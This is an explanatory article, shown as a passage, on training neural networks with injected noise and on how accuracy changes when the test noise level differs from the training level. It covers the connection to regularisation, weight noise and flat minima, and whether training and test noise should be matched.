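# Training neural networks with noise: how it affects performance when the noise level changes at test time

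## What does it mean to train at one noise level and test at another?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. An input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes through a series of layers and comes out as an answer, such as the name of an object. The intermediate values are the network's activations. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's answers on a set of examples are close to the correct ones. Researchers often add random perturbations during training, which is called noise injection. They do this either to improve a network that will later work on clean data or to prepare it for noisy data or hardware. In both cases they must choose how strong to make the noise. For the second purpose, the obvious choice is the strength expected in use. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026)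 point out that work on analog computer chips has assumed this choice is right, but their own measurements contradicted it. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of noise in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, and their measurements supported matching the two strengths.

A network's score on its own training examples is a poor guide to its usefulness, so researchers hold other examples back as test data. A network that does about as well on those generalises. One that does much worse has overfitted, meaning it has learned accidental features of the training set that do not recur elsewhere. In *Experiments on learning by back propagation*, Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton (1986) describe a case in which those features were noise. Their network had to decide whether a synthetic sound pattern stayed level or rose at the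 start, from 54 numbers giving the energy in six frequency bands at nine moments. Each example was one of only 50 clean patterns with random noise added. After repeated passes through 1,000 fixed examples, the network was using the particular noise in the difficult cases to tell them apart, and it did poorly on new ones. The researchers then generated a new example, with new noise, every time. After 250,000 of these the network was right 97.8% of the time, which they thought close to the best possible.

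Noise was part of the task there, but around 1990 researchers began to study adding it on purpose. According to *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning*, Sietsma and Dow proposed corrupting the inputs in 1991 as a form of regularisation (anything in training that favours simpler or smoother functions and so limits overfitting). Koistinen and Holmström (1991), in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training With Noise*, studied artificial training examples made by adding noise to real ones. Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, added noise to the weights, and *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* compared noise on inputs, outputs, weights and weight changes. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent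 to Tikhonov Regularization*, linked input noise to an established regularisation method. In a textbook account, *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, Reed and Marks (1999) explained that with fresh noise at every presentation the network never receives the same input twice, so it cannot memorise the data, and that averaging over the noise smooths the function it learns.

A network's task is harder when the test data differ systematically from the training data than when both come from the same source. This difference is called distribution shift, and it occurs, for example, when a network trained on daylight photographs has to work at night. A change of noise level is a distribution shift that an experimenter can control with a single setting, which is much of its appeal for research. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) measured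 the accuracy of pretrained networks at up to eight strengths of each image distortion, including noise. They then trained new networks on some distortions and tested them on others.

### Where the noise enters, and in what form

A neural network with input x and weights w computes f(x, w). Input noise replaces x with x + δ, and weight noise replaces w with w + ε, where δ and ε are random. Activation noise adds a random term to the values that pass between layers.

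Input noise and weight noise disturb a network differently even when they are the same size. A change to one input affects every connection that leaves it, so the effects are correlated, whereas weight noise disturbs each connection separately, as Murray and Edwards noted. Analog chips store weights as physical quantities, such as the conductance of memory cells, and compute with them directly, so a network on such a chip is subject to both weight noise and activation noise. The simulations in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) include errors in writing the weights, which persist from one input to the next, and noise on the result of each multiplication, which is new every time.

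Gaussian noise adds to each value an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Uniform noise draws from a flat distribution between −a and a, which has a standard deviation of a/√3. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a fraction p of the pixels fully black or white, so its strength is a probability, with no obvious way to convert it to σ. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) used p = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for salt-and-pepper noise and σ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for Gaussian noise. They chose the Gaussian levels by comparing how degraded the images looked. Speckle noise tends to be larger where the pixel is brighter.

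Noise formulas that look alike can also behave differently. Tahmassebpur and colleagues define their additive noise as (1 − p)x + pξ, where x is the image and ξ is the random part. Raising p strengthens the noise but also weakens the image, which disappears at p = 1. Plain Gaussian noise, x + δ, leaves the image at full strength.

All of these are random, unlike an adversarial perturbation, which somebody computes to cause an error. Wrong labels are a separate problem, because they corrupt the answer given in training rather than the input.

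### The train-by-test grid

The training noise level, σ_train, is the strength of the noise during training, usually its standard deviation. The test noise level, σ_test, is the strength of the noise during evaluation or use. The basic experiment is to train one network at each of several values of σ_train, test every network at several values of σ_test, and put the scores in a grid.

The table below is part of such a grid from Jacobson and colleagues. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They added Gaussian noise to the weights and scaled it relative to the largest weight in each filter (a small block of weights that work together). Entries are accuracies in per cent.

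| | σ_test = 0 | σ_test = 0.03 | σ_test = 0.05 | σ_test = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ_train = 0 | 79.31 | 71.95 | 56.21 | 47.09 |
| σ_train = 0.03 | 78.96 | 75.82 | 67.97 | 52.57 |
| σ_train = 0.05 | 78.69 | 76.26 | 70.43 | 56.55 |
| σ_train = 0.06 | 78.04 | 75.97 | 71.04 | 59.27 |
| σ_train = 0.08 | 77.05 | 75.15 | 70.96 | 61.36 |

Each row shows how one training level performs across all test conditions. The network trained without noise starts at 79.31% and falls to 47.09%, and plotting its row against σ_test gives its robustness curve. Each column shows which training level does best for the noise expected in use. For σ_test = 0.05, the best entry is at σ_train = 0.06. Training is matched when the two levels are equal.

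Training noise and test noise are both random, so each entry is an average over three trained networks and ten draws of test noise. In the column for 0.05, the two best entries differ by 0.08 percentage points, while scores vary by about one point between draws of noise. Columns often lack a clear peak for this reason, and a claim about the exact best σ_train deserves some suspicion unless the differences are clearly larger than the spread.

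Many papers report only part of the grid of training and test noise levels. *ABNAT* (2026), which studies image and language models for analog chips, sets σ_train equal to the noise at deployment and averages over 30 draws. This is a reasonable way to compare training methods, but it doesn't show whether another σ_train would have done better. Other experiments vary the training noise but test only on clean data, which covers a single column of the grid.

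Two networks "trained at σ = 0.3" may also have been trained quite differently, because σ_train alone doesn't specify what share of the training images were noisy or whether σ varied. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) added noise to only half of the images in each batch, to protect accuracy on clean images, and in some runs drew σ at random from a list. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues kept the noise strength fixed and varied the share of noisy training images in nine steps from 0% to 100%.

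### How large the noise is

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a standard size for classifiers, has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and each receives independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. The Euclidean length of the whole perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Each squared change averages σ², so for d values the length is about σ√d, which here is about 0.1 × 388, or 38.8. Because there are so many values, the length hardly varies between draws, and its standard deviation is about 0.07.

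Yet each pixel changes little. About two thirds of the values move by less than 0.1, or about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. The total is large because so many small changes add up. For comparison, a uniformly mid-grey image has a length of about 194.

Noise of this size is already enough to cause errors. Rusak and colleagues moved each test image in a random Gaussian direction until a standard ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, misclassified it. The median distance was 39.0, which corresponds to σ of roughly 0.1. The conversion is approximate because they clipped the noisy pixels to the valid range, as most image experiments do.

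The length of the noise depends on the image size, so the same σ = 0.1 gives a length of only about 5.5 on a 32 × 32 colour image. The value of σ is easier to compare across image sizes, provided the data are on the same scale. Relative to the pixel range, σ = 0.1 is 255 times weaker on pixels from 0 to 255 than on pixels from 0 to 1. Even noise built to the same specification may not have the same effect. When *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* reproduced another group's simulated chip noise at its nominal level, a language model scored 77.9%, against 76.5% in the original publication. The noise had to be 10% stronger before the scores agreed.

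### ImageNet-C and averaged scores

Much of the evidence on image classifiers comes from one benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and damaged them in 15 ways: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four kinds of blur, four weather-like effects including brightness, and four digital distortions such as JPEG compression. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper. Each corruption has five grades of severity, so the result, ImageNet-C, has 75 damaged versions of the same test set. The grades range, in their words, "from negligible to pulverizing". For Gaussian noise Rusak and colleagues list the values of σ, and the lengths follow from the calculation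 above, before clipping:

| Severity | σ | Approximate length, 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 31 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 47 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 70 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 101 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 147 |

The official score for a corruption is the sum of a network's error rates over the five severities, expressed as a percentage of the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. The mean of these scores over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. ResNet-50 scores 80 on Gaussian noise, meaning that its error rates added up to 80% of AlexNet's.

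Averaging accuracy over severities hides the shape of the robustness curve. For example, a hypothetical network with accuracies of 70, 65, 55, 40 and 20% at severities 1 to 5 has the same 50% average as one with 55, 53, 50, 47 and 45%. Yet the first is much better for a camera with slight noise, and the second for a very noisy one. Real curves also start to drop at different severities. In *SwordBench* (2026), the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, dropped visibly from severity 3 under Gaussian noise but only from severity 4 under shot noise. An average over severities is therefore nearly useless for studying how to match σ_train to σ_test, which requires the score at each severity.

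### What counts as an improvement

"Noise training helps" can mean that the network performs better on clean data (the σ_test = 0 column of the grid), on the noise it trained with (the matched cells), or on levels or kinds of noise absent from training. A gain on one of these is no evidence of a gain on another, and sometimes one improves while another gets worse. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) alternates clean and noisy passes through the training data. Making the noisy passes more frequent can lower clean accuracy while raising accuracy on corrupted images.

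A network that "copes better" with noise may make fewer mistakes on noisy images, or noise may add fewer mistakes to those it already makes. The first can be true simply because the network makes fewer mistakes on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative score, which subtracts the clean error first and so measures only the error that corruption adds. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, far better than AlexNet's 100, but its relative score of 105.0 is slightly worse than AlexNet's. Its advantage on corrupted images therefore came from being more accurate on clean images.

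ImageNet-C can also make it unclear whether a network is being tested on noise it trained with. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions because this would make a network look more robust than it is. They supply four extra corruptions, including speckle noise, for tuning. A network trained with Gaussian noise has already seen a type of corruption that is in the test. Rusak and colleagues put scores affected by this overlap in brackets and report a second average that excludes the noise corruptions.

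## Why does noise during training act as a regulariser?

Training normally minimises the loss, a number that measures how wrong a network's answers are. When fresh noise is added each time an example is presented, training instead minimises the average loss over all the noise that could have occurred. This average is usually the loss without noise plus a penalty on steep functions. For a linear model, this result is exact and its derivation is short.

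### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so f(x) = w·x. Its squared error is (w·x − y)², where y is the correct answer. Now add noise δ to the input, with independent entries of mean zero and standard deviation σ. The squared error becomes

(w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y)(w·δ) + (w·δ)².

The middle term averages to zero because δ does. The last averages to σ²|w|², where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. Hence

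average loss = (w·x − y)² + σ²|w|².

This is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that keeps weights small by adding their squares to the loss. The result holds for any σ and does not require Gaussian noise.

*Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) describes the same effect in terms of the data, where the noise adds σ² to the variance in every direction. In a linear model, this multiplies the fitted weight along a principal direction with variance v by v/(v + σ²). With σ = 0.5, a weight keeps 94% of its value if v = 4 but only 14% if v = 0.04. The noise therefore shrinks weights most in directions where the inputs hardly vary, which is where overfitting tends to be worst because a few accidental examples can determine the weight.

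### Nonlinear networks

The slopes of a nonlinear network differ from one input to the next. Close to a training input x, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the output:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ·∇f + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here the gradient ∇f lists the slopes of the output with respect to each input, and the matrix H of second derivatives describes how those slopes change. Subtracting y, squaring, averaging over the noise and keeping terms up to σ² gives

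average loss ≈ (f − y)² + σ²|∇f|² + σ²(f − y)∇²f,

where ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives along the input axes. The first term is the clean loss. The second penalises steepness, and for a linear model, whose gradient is w, it is the ridge penalty again. The third comes from the curvature of f. If f has a valley at x, noise raises the average output, which makes the loss worse when the output was already too high and better when it was too low. This term can therefore be negative, and nothing limits how negative it can become.

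Bishop credited an earlier derivation of the expansion to Webb. His own result was that the awkward third term makes no difference at the optimum. Suppose that the data are unlimited and the network is flexible enough to represent any function. The lowest clean squared error then comes from giving, at each x, the average of all the answers y that occur with that x. Small noise moves this optimum by an amount of order σ². At the new optimum f − y, averaged over those answers, is also of order σ², so the third term is of order σ⁴, which the expansion ignores anyway. Individual answers may still lie far from f. What remains is the clean loss plus σ²|∇f|², a case of Tikhonov regularisation, the general practice of penalising squared derivatives of a function. (Bishop's printed formula gives the third term half the weight that direct expansion does, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.)

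The two losses share a minimum but differ elsewhere, so the argument does not show that noise and an explicit penalty act alike early in training. It also needs adjusting for finite data, where two examples seldom have exactly the same input, so the "average answer" is usually just one label. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, therefore require the network to fit its training data, f(x) ≈ y. Large networks often do this on clean data but may not when the noise is strong.

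Jacobsen and colleagues focused on the direction of the noise. Real data tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, since most arrangements of pixels don't look like a photograph of anything. Gaussian noise spreads over all dimensions, so it points mostly away from that surface. They showed that noise confined to directions along the surface penalises only the learned function's slopes in those directions. On strongly curved surfaces in three dimensions, this noise led to better generalisation than Gaussian noise. This suggests that much of the penalty from Gaussian noise restrains the function in directions where clean test data hardly vary.

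Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Bishop's penalty for an output probability p is proportional to |∇p|²/(p(1 − p)). In terms of the logit z, the raw score that the network converts into a probability, this equals p(1 − p)|∇z|². The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99, so the penalty for the same logit slope is about 25 times larger for the uncertain prediction. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) derives a similar expansion for a speech decoder with many output classes, with the same two terms: the slopes of the logits weighted by the curvature of the loss, and the curvature of the logits weighted by the slope of the loss.

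*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) tested how much of the effect the slope penalty explains in practice. The paper derives the penalty for noise on the input and every hidden layer, where it becomes a sum of squared slopes from each noisy layer to the output, and then estimates the remainder that the penalty leaves out. In untrained six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, the penalty was larger than the remainder in every batch, for noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and it stayed larger through the first 100 training steps. This is limited evidence, because a smaller remainder can still matter and 100 steps is very early in training. A second test is more convincing because it compared test loss directly. At a variance of 0.1, networks trained with the explicit penalty and no noise had nearly the same test loss throughout training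 as networks trained with noise.

### How small is small noise?

For squared error there is an exact formula at any noise level. If f̄ is the output averaged over the noise, then

average loss = (f̄ − y)² + the variance of f(x + δ).

For the model f(x) = x² with one training point, x = 1 and y = 1, the exact average squared error under Gaussian input noise with standard deviation σ is 4σ² + 3σ⁴. The expansion to order σ² gives 4σ². The two values are close at σ = 0.1 (0.0403 and 0.0400) but far apart at σ = 1 (7 and 4).

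So whether σ counts as small depends on how quickly the function bends. *Noise Injection* (Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron, 1997) made this precise by connecting Gaussian noise with the heat equation: averaging over the noise smooths the loss in the same way that diffusion smooths temperature over time. A ripple sin(ωx) keeps a fraction exp(−σ²ω²/2) of its height, which the second-order approximation puts at 1 − σ²ω²/2. When σω = 0.5, the true value is 88.2% and the approximation is 87.5%. When σω = 2, the true value is 13.5%, but the approximation is −100%, which means the ripple keeps its full height and is inverted.

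The Taylor expansion fails more badly near sharp decision boundaries. Suppose f is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and a training point with label 1 lies at x = 0.2. Every derivative of f is zero at that point, so the expansion predicts no penalty at any noise level. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 moves the point across the boundary 16% of the time, so the average squared error is 0.16.

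Networks built with ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, fall between these cases because they consist of linear pieces joined at kinks. Within one piece, the expansion of the squared error is exact for any σ, but noise that crosses a kink adds corrections. *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning* (Levi, Bloch and colleagues, 2022) found that the kinks did not change its qualitative conclusions. The paper also gave the full series beyond the second order and warned that, for a general loss, all the terms may be equally important or the series may not converge.

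### Theory for noise of any size

Koistinen and Holmström had an answer for strong noise as early as 1991. With unlimited noisy copies of the training examples, a sufficiently flexible network approaches

f(x) = Σ yᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/σ) / Σ k((x − xᵢ)/σ),

where k is the probability density of the noise before scaling by σ. This is a weighted average of the training answers in which nearer examples count more. Statisticians call it kernel regression, and σ plays the part of the bandwidth, the distance over which the method averages. In an artificial two-class problem with 44 training examples, noise reduced a network's error rate from 28.1% to 18.9%. Kernel regression itself scored 20.1%, and no classifier could have done better than 11.6%. The researchers chose σ by methods that leave out one example at a time, and concluded that it "cannot be selected blindly". A real network has limited flexibility,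 however, so its architecture also affects what it does between training points, and the formula leaves that out.

A different way to get exact results is to simplify the network. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, studied a random feature model, a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer in which only the output weights w train. They made ℓ noisy copies of every training input beforehand and fitted w to all of them by squared error. As ℓ grows, the training and test errors approach those of a model trained on clean inputs with a modified activation function and an extra penalty ½wᵀRw, where

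R = a²FᵀF + b²I.

F holds the first-layer weights, I is the identity matrix, and a and b depend on the noise level and the activation function. The b² term is the ordinary ridge penalty. The a² term makes the ridge weighted, with a heavier penalty on combinations of features that respond strongly to the input.

The theorem doesn't require small noise, but it assumes that the inputs and noise are Gaussian, and that the random first layer satisfies certain regularity conditions. It also assumes that the numbers of examples, inputs and features all grow towards infinity in fixed proportion, with ℓ growing more slowly. The proof relies on a conjecture that the researchers call correlated Gaussian equivalence. Under this conjecture, replacing each nonlinear feature with a linear one plus independent Gaussian terms, with matching averages and correlations, leaves the errors unchanged in the limit.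 An earlier proof covers a special case without injected noise. For other cases, the researchers offer an intuitive argument and simulations, which agreed closely with the predictions at around 500 input dimensions. The simulations are good evidence for the model they tested, but real images are far from Gaussian.

The same analysis covers training with few noise draws. Without noise, the test error of such a model peaks when it has as many features as training examples, because it then has just enough freedom to fit them all exactly. With ℓ noisy copies of each example, there are ℓ times as many examples to fit, and in the simulations the peak moved to ℓ features per original example. Noise with few copies can therefore move the peak to larger models instead of removing it. In some settings, about 70 to 100 copies were enough to come close to the limit of infinitely many copies.

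When noise is drawn afresh at every update, successive updates average over it. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) point out in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* that training then needs many more presentations of the data. Using more draws per update may not help, however. In *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Leblanc, Lebel and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of a small image classifier on CIFAR-100. Its test error was 61.9% with one draw per update and 62.6% with 128.

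Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, extended the theory to almost any random change of the input. They also assume squared error and train only the last layer, with weights θ, but the layers below may be any fixed network. If the noise does not change the labels, the average loss is exactly the squared error on the average features plus θᵀΛθ, where Λ is the covariance that the noise produces in the features. For Gaussian noise on a plain linear model, Λ = σ²I, which gives ridge regression. Their formula for the test error requires further assumptions about large data sets and smooth features. It implies that when the features cannot represent the true function, stronger noise can reduce the variance without steadily increasing the bias, whereas regularisation is usually described as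 trading more bias for less variance.

### Salt-and-pepper noise

Gaussian noise leaves each pixel unchanged on average, which is why the first-order term disappeared from the expansion. Salt-and-pepper noise doesn't. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* works this out for pixel values between 0 and 1. A corrupted pixel is equally likely to become 0 or 1, so its new value averages ½, and with a corruption probability of p the average change in a pixel of value x is p(½ − x). White pixels darken, black pixels brighten and mid-grey ones stay where they are. Writing L for the loss, the expansion now has a first-order term,

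p(½ − x)·∇L,

as well as a second-order term in which the curvature for each pixel has the weight (p/2)(½ − x + x²). That weight is twice as large for black and white pixels as for mid-grey ones.

To first order, adding the term p(½ − x)·∇L to the loss L gives the loss on the same image with its contrast reduced by a fraction p, so this part of the effect amounts to training on slightly faded images. This is a simpler interpretation than the paper's, which treats the first-order term as a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input (the Jacobian penalty of its abstract). The paper's derivation shows only that the term cannot exceed a multiple of the gradient's length, so the term could still be small or negative.

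Two further approximations limit the result. First, the paper drops the terms that involve pairs of pixels, on the grounds that they scale with p² and vanish in large batches. But their average over the noise is proportional to p²(½ − xᵢ)(½ − xⱼ), which is not generally zero, and the experiments use p up to 0.65. Second, the result assumes a small displacement, which a small p doesn't guarantee because each affected pixel becomes fully black or white. On a 224 × 224 colour image, p = 0.01 changes about 1,500 values, and the displacement has a Euclidean length of roughly 19 to 27, compared with 31 for Gaussian noise at the mildest ImageNet-C severity.

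Morisset and colleagues' exact theory for a linear model avoids these problems. In their version, the replacement values have mean zero and variance s². The model then fits inputs shrunk to (1 − p)x, with a penalty of p[(1 − p)x² + s²] on the squared weight of each input. Unlike the ridge penalty, this penalty is larger for inputs with larger magnitudes.

### Noise on the weights, and flat minima

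The same expansion applies to noise on the weights. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every weight,

average loss ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) tr ∇²L(w),

where the last factor, the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures of the loss along all the weight axes. Training therefore favours weights at which the loss surface is flat. At larger σ the formula fails as it does for inputs, but Leblanc and colleagues point out a description that holds at any level: the average loss is the original loss surface blurred by the noise distribution.

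Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, split the curvature into two parts, much as in Bishop's argument. One part drops out for certain networks, including ReLU networks, and also when the model is large enough to fit the data perfectly. For squared error, what is left penalises the squared slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. The smallest possible example is f(x) = w₂w₁x, for which the average loss is exactly

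(w₂w₁x − y)² + σ²x²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴x².

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, so input noise affects them equally. Under weight noise, however, the middle term is 2σ²x² for the first pair and about 100σ²x² for the second. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) draws a similar distinction for linear networks with weight matrices, where the error under weight noise also depends on the individual layers and not only on their product.

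With k hidden units, the σ⁴ term becomes kσ⁴x², so it grows with the width of the network. Orvieto and colleagues found that this kind of variance explodes in very wide networks, however small σ is. They avoided this by adding noise to only one layer at each step, which removes the products of noise from different layers.

The idea that flat minima help a network perform well on new data goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s. A common intuition is that the loss surface for test data resembles a slightly shifted copy of the training surface. A small shift hardly changes the loss in a wide valley but can raise it sharply in a narrow one. In support of the idea, *Flatness After All?* (2025) cites work in which the trace of the Hessian during initial training correlated strongly with a model's generalisation gap on later tasks. Leblanc and colleagues also found that weight noise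 reduced the test error on clean CIFAR-100 data from 69.9% without noise to 62.4% at σ = 0.02, although the error was back up to 67.6% at σ = 0.08. On two text classification tasks, the gain was at most 0.11 percentage points.

The argument has a well-known weakness, which the pair (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) illustrates. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's outputs, so sharp minima can generalise well. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that flat minima can also generalise poorly, even in convex problems, where the loss surface is a single bowl. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) finds the same for small classifiers, partly because cross-entropy flattens out by itself as the training loss approaches zero. Gradient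 descent did not reach those bad solutions in its experiments, however, and the paper also finds that flatness implies generalisation within parts of the data range. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) adds that any guarantee covering all minima up to a given curvature becomes uninformative once that curvature is too large. Weight noise has been shown mathematically to lead towards flatter minima, but the link between flatness and better test accuracy is still an empirical pattern with known exceptions.

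### From the penalty to other test levels

The small-noise penalty depends on slopes at the training points, but performance under stronger test noise depends on the function further from those points. Suppose a decision boundary lies 0.5 from a training point in a one-dimensional problem. Training noise with σ = 0.1 crosses it about three times in ten million draws, so training does practically nothing to move it. Test noise with σ = 0.5 crosses it 16% of the time. The penalty would be the same for a network with the same slope at the training point but no boundary nearby.

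Even for small noise, the penalty describes only the loss on the training set, while the best σ_train for new data also depends on how much the network would otherwise overfit. Morisset and colleagues' exact formula for test error accounts for overfitting but assumes clean test data. For weight noise, Jacobson and colleagues derived an upper bound on the test loss that allows σ_train and σ_test to differ, valid when both are small and σ_train is larger. Raising σ_train increases the training loss under noise, which is one part of the bound, but reduces another part that depends on |w|²/σ_train². The σ_train that minimises the bound need not equal σ_test.

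## Should the training noise match the noise expected at test?

Training noise should match test noise if the aim is the lowest average loss on inputs with noise of strength σ_test, and if the data are unlimited, the model is unrestricted and the optimiser is perfect. Training at σ_train = σ_test minimises the average loss over the training examples, which equals the test average when the data are unlimited. An unrestricted model can represent the function with the lowest average loss, and a perfect optimiser will find it, so no other training level can produce a better network for σ_test.

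The best function usually depends on the noise level. Suppose a network must recover a number x, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1, from a noisy copy x + δ, where the noise δ has standard deviation σ. Dividing the noisy copy by 1 + σ² gives the lowest squared error, which means multiplying it by 0.8 at σ = 0.5 and by 0.5 at σ = 1. A network that learned the factor 0.8 lets through too much noise at σ = 1, and one that learned 0.5 shrinks its answers too much at σ = 0.5.

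Training at a different noise level can work just as well, though. If two equally common classes sit at −1 and +1 and the noise is Gaussian, the best boundary between them is at zero whatever the noise level. So given unlimited data, networks trained at σ = 0.2 and σ = 2 would classify equally well. A mismatch does harm only if it changes the learned function in a way that affects the score.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested the matching rule on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They gave each pixel a probability p of being replaced by a random grey value, and varied p separately for training (p_train) and testing (p_test). The networks had three hidden layers of 128 units. At each p_test, accuracy rose and then fell as p_train increased, peaking near p_train = p_test. Each network was still most accurate on clean images, whatever its p_train.

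Their theory of heavy corruption suggests why the best p_train rises with p_test. As p_train approaches 1, a wide network ends up assigning each test image to the class whose average training image is closest. This rule is crude for clean digits because it ignores most of their detail, but little detail is left to use when noise has replaced nearly all the pixels.

### The principle of adaptation

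Physicists arrived at the matching rule around 1990 while studying attractor networks, which work as memories. In the simplest version, each neuron is either on or off. At every step, it adds up the weighted signals from the neurons connected to it and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Training sets the connections so that certain patterns of on and off neurons, called stored patterns, stay unchanged when the neurons update. If the network starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern, repeated updates may repair it. All the starting states that lead to a stored pattern make up its basin of attraction.

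The noise here is the fraction of neurons in the wrong state. Physicists often express it as an overlap, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 when half the neurons are wrong. In *Training noise adaptation in attractor neural networks* (1990), Wong and Sherrington looked for the connections that minimise the output error when the inputs are noisy copies with a chosen overlap. In *Adaptive optimization in neural networks* (1992), they used the term "principle of adaptation" for the idea that a network performs best in an environment identical to the one it trained in, and applied it to noisy retrieval and to networks that lose some of their connections.

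For a single update, the argument from the definition applies again. With repeated updates, the noise falls as the network repairs the pattern, so it is less clear which level to match. Erichsen and Theumann, in *Optimally adapted multi-state neural networks trained with noise*, explain that the training overlap should equal the overlap of the state in which the network finally settles. That state depends on the training, so the two have to be found together, by finding a value m for which a network trained at overlap m returns an output with overlap m when given an input with overlap m. The calculation is exact for very sparsely connected networks. They report that networks adapted in this way clearly outperform networks trained with infinitesimal noise, except when there is little retrieval noise and few stored patterns.

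Training noise that matches the final state does not necessarily produce the widest basins. Wong and Sherrington's 1990 analysis found that more training noise made the retrieved pattern less accurate but helped the network recover from worse damage if it stored few enough patterns. In *Neural Networks Optimally Trained with Noisy Data* (1993), they described training noise as a tool that widens the basins but reduces precision. A memory that should turn a badly damaged pattern into an exact copy needs both wide basins and precision, and no single training noise level matches both the start and the end of that process. For a narrow range of storage levels, the network lost its ability to retrieve patterns as the training noise increased, then regained it as the noise increased further.

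In *Probing the basins of attraction of a recurrent neural network*, Heerema and van Leeuwen later tested such networks at noise levels other than the one they were designed for. They calculated the connections for 256 neurons and 32 patterns using a formula that includes a noise level b, the probability that a neuron is in the wrong state. They then presented patterns with error probabilities from 0 to 0.1 and counted how often one update restored every neuron. At 0.02, or about five wrong neurons, the network restored all the patterns for a wide range of b. At higher test levels, raising b above zero helped up to a point. They concluded that the principle of adaptation holds, but that the training and test noise need not be exactly identical.

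van Leeuwen and Wemmenhove trained networks of 128 neurons on 32 patterns with b = 0, 0.05 and 0.1, and allowed up to ten updates for exact recovery. Both networks trained with noise recovered more patterns than the one trained without it, and b = 0.1 gave the largest basins. This was the highest level in the comparison, so the results show that noise helps but not where the benefit ends. They don't single out the matched level either.

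Similar results have appeared for image classifiers that use a differential equation to move each input towards one of several attractors, one for each class. Training with noise made the classifier in *Stable Attractors for Neural networks classification via Ordinary Differential Equations (SA-nODE)* (2023) markedly more robust. *Engineered Ordinary Differential Equations as Classification Algorithm (EODECA)* (2023) reports that moderate training noise appeared to enlarge the basins of attraction, but the improvement seemed to reach a limit.

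### A worked example with one weight

The argument for matching training noise to test noise assumes unlimited data. A small calculation illustrates what can happen when data are limited, though it does not model any real network.

Suppose y = w·x plus random error (the label noise), where the single input x has a mean square of 1. If we estimate w with an ordinary fit to n examples, the variance of the estimate is the label-noise variance divided by n. Dividing this by w² gives r, the squared relative error of the fitted weight. For example, if the label-noise variance is 10w², r is 1 with 10 examples and 0.1 with 100.

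Training with fresh input noise has the ridge effect and multiplies the fitted weight by

c = 1/(1 + σ_train²).

Now test the model on inputs with noise σ_test and compare its output with w·x. The expected squared error, divided by w², is

(c − 1)² + c²r + σ_test²c²(1 + r).

The first term is the cost of shrinking the weight. The second comes from the error in the fitted weight, and the third from the test noise that the weight passes on to the output. Collecting the terms gives 1 − 2c + Ac², where A = (1 + σ_test²)(1 + r). This is smallest at c = 1/A, which means

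1 + σ_train² = (1 + σ_test²)(1 + r).

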